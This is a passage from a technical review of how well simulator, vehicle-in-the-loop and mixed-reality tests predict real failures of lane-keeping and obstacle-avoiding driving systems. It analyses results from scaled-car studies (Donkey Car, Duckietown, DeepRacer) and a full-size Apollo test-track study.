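The exact agreement at 4 of 8 is also partly luck. A system that fails half the time has only about a 27% chance of failing exactly four times in eight runs. The real-world count is slightly biased because the researchers stopped at the fourth success, so the eighth run was bound to be a success, and four of the first seven had failed.

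### How closely the paths matched

The researchers also compared the paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, from start to end, without either turning back. The table gives the average distance from the real car's path, in metres.

| | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
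| Steering network, easy | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Steering network, hard | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| Steering network, new room | 3.73 | not run | 0.40 |
| Modular system, easy | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Modular system, hard | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Modular system, new room | 0.37 | not run | 0.15 |

The largest values probably reflect the failures more than the steering. In pure simulation, the steering network completed only 44% of the track in the hard scenario. The real car continued to the far side of the room, so the value had to be at least the distance from there to where the simulated car stopped. These values are therefore not independent evidence that the driving differed.

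The easy scenario is more informative because every run finished. In it, giving the car real motion hardly changed the match to the real runs for the modular system (from 0.31 to 0.32 metres) and improved it slightly for the steering network. Mixed reality came closer for both (0.19 and 0.27 metres). Lambertenghi and colleagues don't report how far apart two real runs of the same scenario were, so some of the remaining difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

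### Tracing a failure to the images or the motion

Each step from one mode to the next changes only part of the test. The hard scenario is the only one in which the researchers ran all four modes and the results differed between them.

| Mode | What has changed from the row above | Steering network: failures | Modular system: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real motion | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
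| Mixed reality | real lane lines, floor and room | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Real world | real obstacles | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

Real images prevented all five of the steering network's failures, whereas real motion prevented none. A difference of five failures to none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In mixed reality the network avoided obstacles that were still virtual, so the failures must have come from the simulated lines, floor or background, perhaps in combination with the obstacles.

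The modular system's results are much less clear. Its failures rose from none to two with real motion, and to four when real depth data was added. With eight runs per mode, either increase could easily be chance, so the equal increases are weak evidence that motion and sensing contribute equally. Even the difference between none and four failures has a p-value of about 0.08.

The researchers then bypassed the depth sensor and gave the modular system the obstacles' exact positions. With this change, the real car completed all eight runs in the hard scenario. They conclude that sensing caused the original four failures, and that the problem did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal depth data.

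This is good evidence that sensing was part of the cause, because the car and the track stayed the same. But exact positions give the planner more information than a perfect sensor would, because they can include obstacles that are not yet in view. The researchers attribute the original failures to obstacles appearing late. With more warning, a car can start to turn earlier and has more room for steering errors. The failures may therefore have required both late detection and a car that turned less sharply than planned.

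The design also lacks a mode that combines real images with simulated motion. Such a mode would be hard to build, because a real camera would have to follow the simulated car's path. Without it, the study tests the effect of motion only when the images are simulated. The steering network already failed every run with those images, so real motion could not have raised its failure count. Simulated motion might still have caused failures with real images, for example by letting the car turn more sharply than it really can.

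The new-room scenario doesn't help separate the causes either. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out vehicle-in-the-loop testing there because they expected the room to affect mainly perception, but those runs would have tested that expectation. The modular system completed the same track with the same car, so the car could physically drive it. The images are therefore the most likely reason the steering network failed, though this isn't proven.

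### The same commands, different motion

The researchers also tested motion without any driving system. They recorded throttle and steering commands from the real car and replayed them in the simulator, then compared how the two cars moved. In other tests, a controller steered each car towards fixed points on the floor or braked at a given position.

| | Real car | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop |
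|---|---|---|---|
| Average turning radius, left | 1.79 m | 0.98 m | 1.79 m |
| Average turning radius, right | 1.14 m | 0.98 m | 1.14 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m | 0.23 m |
| Distance from the real path, straight line | | 0.07 m | 0.008 m |
| Distance from the real path, sharp turn | | 0.38 m | 0.01 m |

The real car turned much less sharply to the left than to the right. The paper suggests that the simulator was calibrated on right turns, but a simpler explanation is that the simulated car steers equally well both ways and the real one doesn't. A slightly misaligned steering linkage could cause the real car's uneven steering.

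A driving system in a closed-loop test can compensate for some of the 81-centimetre difference in turning radius between the real and simulated cars. Over half a metre of driving, a left turn moves the real car about 7 centimetres sideways and the simulated one about 13. The system receives about 16 new views over that distance, so it can respond to the first few centimetres by steering more, as long as the wheels can still turn further. In the sharpest bends they can't, which may be why the path error rises from 7 centimetres on a straight line to 38 in a sharp turn.

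The researchers report that vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminates the actuation gap, the difference in how the car responds to commands. This was inevitable because the real-world tests use the same physical car. The vehicle-in-the-loop path differed from the real one by no more than a centimetre in several tests, and by a millimetre in the straight-line throttle tests. Two separate runs of a model car would hardly ever match this closely, so these figures probably describe how accurately the virtual car mirrors the physical one during a run.

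The exception is braking, where the vehicle-in-the-loop car stopped 5 centimetres later than the real one, a larger error than in pure simulation. At the real car's speed of 0.43 metres per second, that corresponds to a delay of about 0.12 seconds. If the delay comes from passing the position through the simulator, it could also affect steering, but the paper doesn't examine this.

The throttle results are harder to use because they contradict each other. According to the paper's table, the real car travelled 2.87 metres at an average speed of 0.61 metres per second, while the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres further at an average speed 0.43 metres per second lower. At 0.18 metres per second, the simulated car would have needed about 20 seconds to cover that distance, but the trials lasted only three. The two cars evidently responded differently to the throttle, but it isn't clear which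 was faster.

### How realistic the combined images were

To check the mixed-reality images, the researchers placed real obstacles in front of the car and compared their positions in the camera image with those of virtual obstacles. They measured overlap as the area shared by both outlines divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Distance to the obstacles | Overlap, one obstacle in the centre | Overlap, two obstacles at the sides |
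|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 80 cm | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 120 cm | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 160 cm | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Virtual obstacles straight ahead were mostly in the right place, but those at the sides were not. At 160 centimetres, the outlines of the paired obstacles shared less than a third of their combined area. The researchers attribute this to lens distortion and imperfect calibration. These errors may matter in the hard scenario, where an obstacle on a bend appears towards the side of the image, although the verdicts there matched.

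They also compared whole images using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that is 1 for identical images. Fully simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones in the obstacle tests, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Mixed-reality images scored higher mostly because everything in them except the obstacles comes from the real camera. The score doesn't measure how realistic the obstacles look.

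The steering network drove on simulated images on the same track in both the easy and hard scenarios, but never failed in the easy one. The low similarity of the simulated images, which the paper uses to explain the failures in the hard scenario, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Low similarity may leave the network with less margin for error, which it needs only when an obstacle forces it away from the middle of a bend.

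### Do images matter more than motion?

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in perception contribute more to the reality gap than differences in actuation. Stocco goes further in his 2026 lecture slides and calls perception the dominant source of failure. But on the same slide he says that pure simulation misrepresents outcomes because its dynamics are oversimplified, which would make motion the main problem.

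The conclusion about perception is well supported for this steering network in the hard scenario, and the modular system's results are consistent with it. But the experiment doesn't establish a general rule, because several of its features favoured this conclusion.

The network had trained only on real images. This set-up is realistic, since companies often train on real recordings and test in a simulator, but it means the study partly measures how the network copes with unfamiliar images. Biagiola and colleagues trained one network on images from all their simulators to avoid this problem. A network trained on both real and simulated images might have completed the hard scenario in all four modes, which would have made the motion differences easier to see.

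The cars were also slow. On a circle of radius 1.14 metres at 0.61 metres per second, the sideways acceleration v²/r is about 0.33 m/s², or 3% of gravity. The tyres would hardly slip at that level, so errors in the simulator's model of grip had little chance to affect the results, though they would matter more on a faster car.

In all four modes, the driving system ran on the workstation. Even the real car sent its camera images there and waited for a reply. This makes the comparison fairer, because the computing time is the same in every mode. But the study may understate the role of timing, since a self-contained car's small on-board computer may take longer to produce each command. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes small robots that receive simulated sensor data from CARLA but compute their own commands on board.

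Finally, the obstacles make it hard to apply the result to lane keeping. In the hard scenario, the steering network left the lane as it steered to avoid an obstacle. It stayed in its lane in all four modes in the easy scenario, which had the same bends. The researchers did not run the network on an empty track, so the false alarm shows only that it couldn't avoid obstacles and stay in its lane at the same time on simulated images. It might have managed lane keeping alone. The same uncertainty applies to the new room, where the real car left the track in every run after completing 37% of it on average.

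All of this evidence comes from two tracks. Repeating a run five times shows that the result is stable for one arrangement of bends and obstacles, but not whether it would hold for another. Lambertenghi and colleagues used the same layout for the easy and hard scenarios because they found it impractical to build many physical tracks by hand. Studies such as MultiSim generate hundreds of roads, and the failures they find depend on the shape of each road.

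### Many roads on one empty floor

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing could remove this limit because the road exists only in the simulator. The physical car would drive across a bare floor while its network received images of a different generated road in each run, so nobody would have to print or tape down a road.

A tester would first scale each generated road to the car and check that it fits on the floor. At 1:16, the 70-metre roads that Sorokin and colleagues used would be about 4.4 metres long and would fit in the main room if they curve in the right way. The bends are a bigger problem, because a radius of 4 metres would shrink to 25 centimetres, far tighter than the car's average circles of 1.14 and 1.79 metres. The generator would have to leave out bends the car can't make, or every network would fail on them.

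The car would then drive to the starting point and run the loop described above until it reached the end of the road or left its lane. The motion-capture system would measure XTE directly. A run of 4.4 metres at 0.6 metres per second takes about 7 seconds. Allowing 30 seconds per road, including the return to the start, 100 roads would take under an hour. At the five minutes per physical test assumed in the one-track study, they would take more than eight hours.

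The technology for this already exists. In *FlightGoggles* (2019), real drones fly in a motion-capture room while a Unity-based simulator supplies their camera images. In Ahmad and colleagues' testbed, the virtual copies of the robots have their physics switched off and follow the real robots' measured positions, much as in the Donkey Car study. But researchers have rarely tried this approach with small cars. The 2026 survey lists 28 studies that used vehicle-in-the-loop testing on the road and only one with a small-scale vehicle.

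The most useful experiment would run every road in both pure simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop mode, whatever the result of the first run. Both modes would use images from the same simulator, so any difference between their results would have to come from the car's motion, the timing or random variation. Repeating each road in each mode would show how much of the difference is random. The experiment would produce the first full pass/fail table for the effect of motion on generated roads. The table would include bends near the steering limit, where the replayed commands already suggest that the simulator is least accurate.

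Such a table would still not show whether a network fails on a real road. The network's input images would never include glare on a lane line, a shadow, motion blur or a cluttered room. In the hard scenario, vehicle-in-the-loop testing repeated all five of the simulator's false alarms, so a tester who took the physical car's behavior as proof would have accepted them as real failures. The car would also drive only on the same flat floor, with the same grip, at speeds low enough for the room.

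Mixed reality could restore some of what is missing. The simulator would draw only lane lines instead of obstacles, and these would be overlaid on the camera's view of the empty floor. Lambertenghi and colleagues drew such lines to check their alignment with the real ones. The average error ranged from 1 to 17 pixels and was largest for the right-hand lane when the car drove clockwise. They reported no runs in which the network steered by the virtual lines, so we don't know whether errors of that size change a test's result.

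Drawn lines would still look cleaner than tape or paint, and they would not darken when a shadow falls across them. To find out how much this matters, a tester could print a small sample of the generated roads, including some where the car had passed the test, and run the car again on the real lines.

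## Evidence from other scaled cars and the step to full-size vehicles

The most direct test of transfer would be to print a sample of generated roads, drive a small car along each one and compare the outcomes with those in simulation. None of the studies cited here did this, but it looks feasible. Stocco and colleagues cite a comparison of scaled vehicles by Verma and colleagues, who concluded that such cars let researchers explore many test tracks quickly under realistic conditions. Couto and colleagues already have a miniature car that drives on printed roads, although they printed only one fixed network.

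Researchers using other scaled cars have mostly kept the road fixed and varied the network. Their results show whether simulator tests predict which networks will drive well on a physical car, but not whether they predict the roads on which a given network will fail.

### Ranking lane followers in Duckietown

Duckietown is a miniature town for teaching and research, where small robots called Duckiebots drive in marked lanes. Researchers can send the same program to its simulator or to a remote physical lab with a single command, according to *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (2020).

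Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021), in *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains*, took ten lane-following programs from a Duckietown contest and ran each several times (they don't give the exact number) in the simulator and on the robot. A run lasted 60 seconds or until the robot crashed. They scored each program on how far it travelled along the lane and how long it survived.

They argue that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the robot's scores as long as it ranks the programs in the same order. For two programs i and j, they set α to 1 if i did better on both scores, 0 if j did, and 0.5 if each did better on one. Their measure adds up |α in simulation − α on the robot| over all pairs, so a perfect simulator scores 0. Each pair that swaps places adds 2, because the sum includes both (i, j) and (j, i). Ten programs form 45 pairs, so their worst possible score is 90.

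To check the measure, Courchesne and colleagues made the simulated robot pull to one side by different amounts. The simulated ranking best matched the physical ranking when the simulated robot drove straight, as the real robot did after calibration. A simulated command delay of 50 milliseconds also worked well, but the simulator apparently blurred its images too much. They show these scores only in charts, without error margins, and ten programs are few for tuning several settings.

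A simulator can rank networks correctly and still mispredict whether they pass a test. Suppose three networks drive for 60, 50 and 40 seconds before failing in simulation, and for 30, 20 and 10 seconds on the robot. The order is the same, but the best network passes a 60-second test in simulation and fails it on the robot.

### Twenty-six networks on one robot

The master's thesis *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (Buitenweg, 2025) has the most complete set of paired results. Buitenweg tested 26 lane-following networks in CARLA, in the Duckietown simulator and on a Duckiebot. The networks controlled only the steering and had learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Each network drove for 100,000 time steps in each simulator and attempted ten laps on the robot, and Buitenweg recorded the share of laps it completed.

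Twenty of the networks were trained in CARLA. They used colour, greyscale or segmented images. In a segmented image, each pixel has a label such as "lane" or "lane marking".

| Images | Networks trained in CARLA | Laps completed in CARLA | Laps completed in the Duckietown simulator | Laps completed on the robot | Correlation, Duckietown simulator and robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8 | 100% | 33% | 34% | 0.80 |
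| Greyscale | 8 | 92% | 18% | 16% | 0.41 |
| Segmented | 4 | 100% | 54% | 53% | 0.89 |

Results in CARLA barely predicted results on the robot. Of the 20 networks, 17 completed every lap in CARLA, while their completion rates on the robot ranged from 0% to 80%. This doesn't show that simpler simulators predict better in general, because the Duckietown simulator reproduced the robot's own loop, whereas the CARLA test used a different road, in the same virtual town where the networks had trained.

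For colour images, completion rates in the Duckietown simulator differed from the robot's by 10.6 percentage points on average. With ten laps per network, chance alone would produce a difference of about 11 points, so the experiment could hardly have shown closer agreement. For greyscale images, the average difference was 14.9 points, roughly twice what chance would explain. The correlation of 0.89 for segmented images is weak evidence, because it comes from four networks, three of which completed exactly half their laps on the robot.

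Those scores of 50% may have arisen because Buitenweg balanced the robot's laps between the inner and outer lanes, so a network that could drive only one of them would complete half. The thesis also describes a network that had trouble with right turns in the Duckietown simulator and then failed in the same way on the robot. This specific failure transferred, but the thesis gives no count of how often that happened.

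### DeepRacer and the speed of the test

DeepRacer is a 1:18 scale car that Amazon Web Services developed for experiments with reinforcement learning. It is a racing platform, but in *DeepRacer* (2019) Balaji, Mallya and colleagues had it follow a track alone. They trained networks in simulation and tested each of 17 networks in 30 physical trials, six in each of five conditions. Four conditions used a printed copy of a simulated track, and the fifth used a track of white tape on an office floor.

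Four of the networks differed only in the maximum speed allowed during training.

| Maximum speed in training | Share of the lap completed in simulation | Successful physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m/s | 100% | 4 of 30 |
| 1 m/s | 100% | 12 of 30 |
| 1.67 m/s | 91.1% | 23 of 30 |
| 2.33 m/s | 57.9% | 24 of 30 |

The networks' ranking in simulation is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on the real car. But the two tests were probably not equally hard. The researchers set the real car's speed by hand, to between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, while the simulated car could presumably go as fast as it had in training. The network with the worst simulated score was therefore attempting a much faster lap. The table also has only one network per speed, so the effect of speed can't be separated from luck in training.

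On the physical track, the car failed more often at the higher speed. Across all 17 networks, it succeeded in 85 of 102 trials at 0.5 metres per second and in 62 of 102 at 1 metre per second.

Balaji and colleagues recommend a harder simulated test, with several starting points, both directions of travel and random errors added to the commands. They report that networks that did consistently well in this test also did well on the real track. They show this in graphs but don't calculate how strong the relationship is.

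### How a delay becomes a sideways error

Driving is harder at higher speeds partly because each steering command is based on an image from a moment earlier. At speed v with delay τ, the car travels vτ before the command takes effect.

A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) with a delay of 0.1 seconds drives 0.83 metres past the point where it should have started to turn. If it then turns with the correct radius, it follows the right curve, but 0.83 metres too far forward. This hardly matters at the start of the bend, because the shift is along the lane. Once the road has turned through an angle θ, the car is about vτ × sin θ too far towards the outside, where v is its speed and τ is the delay. That is 0.42 metres after 30 degrees and 0.83 metres after 90. In a closed-loop test the network can steer more to correct the drift, but each correction also arrives 0.1 seconds late.

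This error may not show up in simulation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) notes that the Duckietown simulator can accommodate a slow algorithm, whereas the robot has to process each image within milliseconds.

Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, measured these effects on a 1:10 Donkey Car. The track was 17 metres long, and a human driver had recorded the training laps at about 2 metres per second. The researchers added a delay before each command and looked for the fastest lap the car could drive reliably. They also trained a second network to predict the command the driver gave 50 milliseconds after each image.

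| Delay | Distance covered at 2 m/s | Fastest lap, ordinary network | Fastest lap, network predicting 50 ms ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 5 cm | 8.5 s | 7.4 s |
| 49 ms | 10 cm | 8.6 s | 7.8 s |
| 74 ms | 15 cm | 10.1 s | 9.1 s |

The ordinary network handled a delay of 49 milliseconds, but at 74 milliseconds it could no longer drive at the speed of its training laps. A simulator that waits for each command would have shown no difference between the three delays. A longer delay also meant fewer commands per second, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of delay.

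Average delays can be misleading too. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) argues that at racing speeds the rare long delays often determine whether a car stays stable. It recommends that researchers publish the whole distribution of delays.

### When the better controller in simulation is worse on the car

Maghsoumi and Fallah use the term "performance flip" for cases where the controller that ranks highest in simulation does worse than the others on the physical car. They attribute it mainly to controllers that exploit unrealistic features of the simulator, such as perfectly smooth motion or ideal sensors.

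Delay alone is enough to produce a flip. In a very simple model, a controller reduces the car's sideways offset y at a rate proportional to the offset it saw τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = −k × y(t − τ)

Without delay, a larger k always corrects an offset faster. A controller with k = 10 per second halves an offset in 0.07 seconds, and one with k = 2 per second takes 0.35 seconds. With a delay τ, the car swings from side to side with growing amplitude if kτ is greater than π/2, about 1.57. If τ is 0.2 seconds, kτ is 2 for the fast controller and 0.4 for the slow one. The fast controller, which did better in simulation, now drives off the road, while the slow one still settles.

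Measured flips are harder to find. Maghsoumi and Fallah report no measurements of their own but cite a comparison of reinforcement-learning designs on F1TENTH cars, which race at 1:10 scale and rely mainly on laser scanners. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) surveys the same platform, now called RoboRacer. It lists the platform's simulators and the known causes of the reality gap but does not compare simulated and physical runs.

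In Buitenweg's lane-following results, some networks that did better than others in simulation did worse on the robot. Among the greyscale networks, the best one in the Duckietown simulator completed 84% of its laps there but 10% on the robot. Two others completed 25% and 23% in the simulator but 50% on the robot. Each network drove ten laps on the robot, so their order there is uncertain, but a drop from 84% to 10% is too large to be chance. That network had trained in the Duckietown simulator, so it may have learned to rely on something that exists only there. However, its colour counterpart trained in the same simulator and completed 99% of its laps there and 100% on the robot.

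The reversal was even starker in CARLA, where the same colour network completed no laps despite being the best of all 26 on the robot. An engineer using CARLA to choose a network would have rejected it first. DeepRacer's reversed ranking is a weaker example because the simulated and physical cars probably drove at different speeds.

### What changes at full size

Even if a simulator matched a small car perfectly, its results might still not transfer to a full-size vehicle, because a scale model can't reproduce every property of a bend at once. In the following example, the model's lane and bend are one-sixteenth of full size.

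| | Speed | Bend radius | Sideways acceleration | Distance covered in 0.1 s, as a share of lane width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size car | 10 m/s | 25 m | 4 m/s² | 29% |
| 1:16 car at one-sixteenth of the speed | 0.63 m/s | 1.56 m | 0.25 m/s² | 29% |
| 1:16 car at a quarter of the speed | 2.5 m/s | 1.56 m | 4 m/s² | 114% |

Sideways acceleration is v²/r, so the small car has to drive at a quarter of the full-size speed to put a comparable demand on its tyres. At that speed, a 0.1-second delay affects it as much as a 0.4-second delay would affect the full-size car. At one-sixteenth of the full-size speed, a delay has the same effect on both cars, but the small car's tyres need little grip. The Donkey Car in the four-mode study drove at about this lower speed.

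Driving more slowly can also make a network fail more often. Tampuu and colleagues trained one network on laps at 1.1 metres per second and another at 0.7. The fast-trained network hit the walls twice in ten laps at its training speed and 16 times at the slower one, because it turned too early. A low-speed test of a full-size car could therefore produce false alarms. DeepRacer's fast-trained networks did well at low speed, perhaps because they had learned by trial and error at more than one speed instead of copying a driver at a single speed.

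Scaled and full-size cars also differ in their tyres and suspension. A scaled car's tyres carry very little weight and often run on carpet or a smooth floor. A full-size car leans in bends and dips when it brakes, which tilts the camera, while a light scaled car with stiff springs hardly tilts. *AutoDRIVE* (2022), which describes a simulator for scaled cars, notes that a driving system developed in a simulator of full-size cars needs considerable retuning for a small car, because the two kinds of car move so differently. Moving a system from a small car to a full-size one should cause trouble for the same reason.

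The camera's position matters at least as much for a steering network. A camera 15 centimetres above the floor on a 1:16 car is equivalent to one 2.4 metres above a real road, which is higher than most windshields. Networks can also be very sensitive to the camera's tilt. Courchesne and colleagues trained networks on simulated images with the camera tilted by 3, 19 or 35 degrees, then ran them on the robot without further training. The score was the number of seconds driven, up to 60, minus penalties for leaving the lane. The networks scored 4.0, 47.4 and 5.4 respectively, compared with about 55 for a network trained on real images.

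The DeepRacer trials suggest that the road surface and markings matter more than background clutter. On the printed track, with barriers hiding the room, the cars succeeded in 62 of 102 trials at 1 metre per second. They succeeded in the same number without the barriers, at similar speeds. On the tape track, which crossed carpet and concrete, they succeeded in only 34. That track also had a different shape, brighter lights and more clutter, so the markings may not be the only reason for the lower number. A public road has worn paint, shadows and other markings that neither track included.

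A small car tests a physical camera, computer and motor working together, which no simulator does. In *Towards Sim2Real Transfer of Autonomy Algorithms using AutoDRIVE Ecosystem* (2023), which is typical of the available evidence, a steering network trained on five simulated laps drove a scaled car for several laps without major deviation. But the paper gives no failure counts for either setting and doesn't include a full-size car.

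### Simulated scenarios on a full-size test track

The most useful full-size comparison with pass/fail results tested pedestrian avoidance rather than lane keeping. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a Lincoln MKZ turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, pausing briefly before continuing. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that used a laser scanner to detect obstacles. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

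The researchers built a digital twin of the test site and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, of which about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. They drove these seven tests 23 times in total.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 runs | 3 runs |
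| **Safe in simulation** | 1 run | 14 runs |

The simulator helped predict which runs would be unsafe on the track. Of the runs it predicted to be unsafe, 63% were unsafe, including one collision, compared with 7% of those it predicted to be safe. These results give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59. But the 23 runs are repetitions of only seven tests, and both unsafe tests also produced safe runs. The only unsafe run it missed came from one of the three tests chosen because they were close to unsafe ones.

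Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. The dummy's platform couldn't start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. In one test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation.

Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four track runs five more times each, using the dummy's actual timing from the track. On a measure of the average difference between two timed paths, the simulations differed from the track run by 0.9 to 1.4 and from each other by 0.2 to 0.4, so random variation within the simulator explains only a small part of the remaining gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one.

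Most of the unsafe runs also had little to do with recognising a road. The researchers attribute four of the six to planning, where Apollo kept switching between yielding and going ahead. They attribute one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to a failure to detect the pedestrian. A steering network such as DAVE-2 has no separate planner, so the 63% can't be used to estimate how often its lane-keeping failures would recur.

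Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, studied a task closer to lane keeping. They trained a controller mostly in simulation to steer a small electric car along a given path, and report that it drove safely from its first run on the real vehicle. This suggests that a simulator can reproduce a full-size car's motion well enough for this task. But the controller received the car's position from satellite navigation, not a camera, so the study doesn't test whether a network that fails on simulated images would also fail on real ones.
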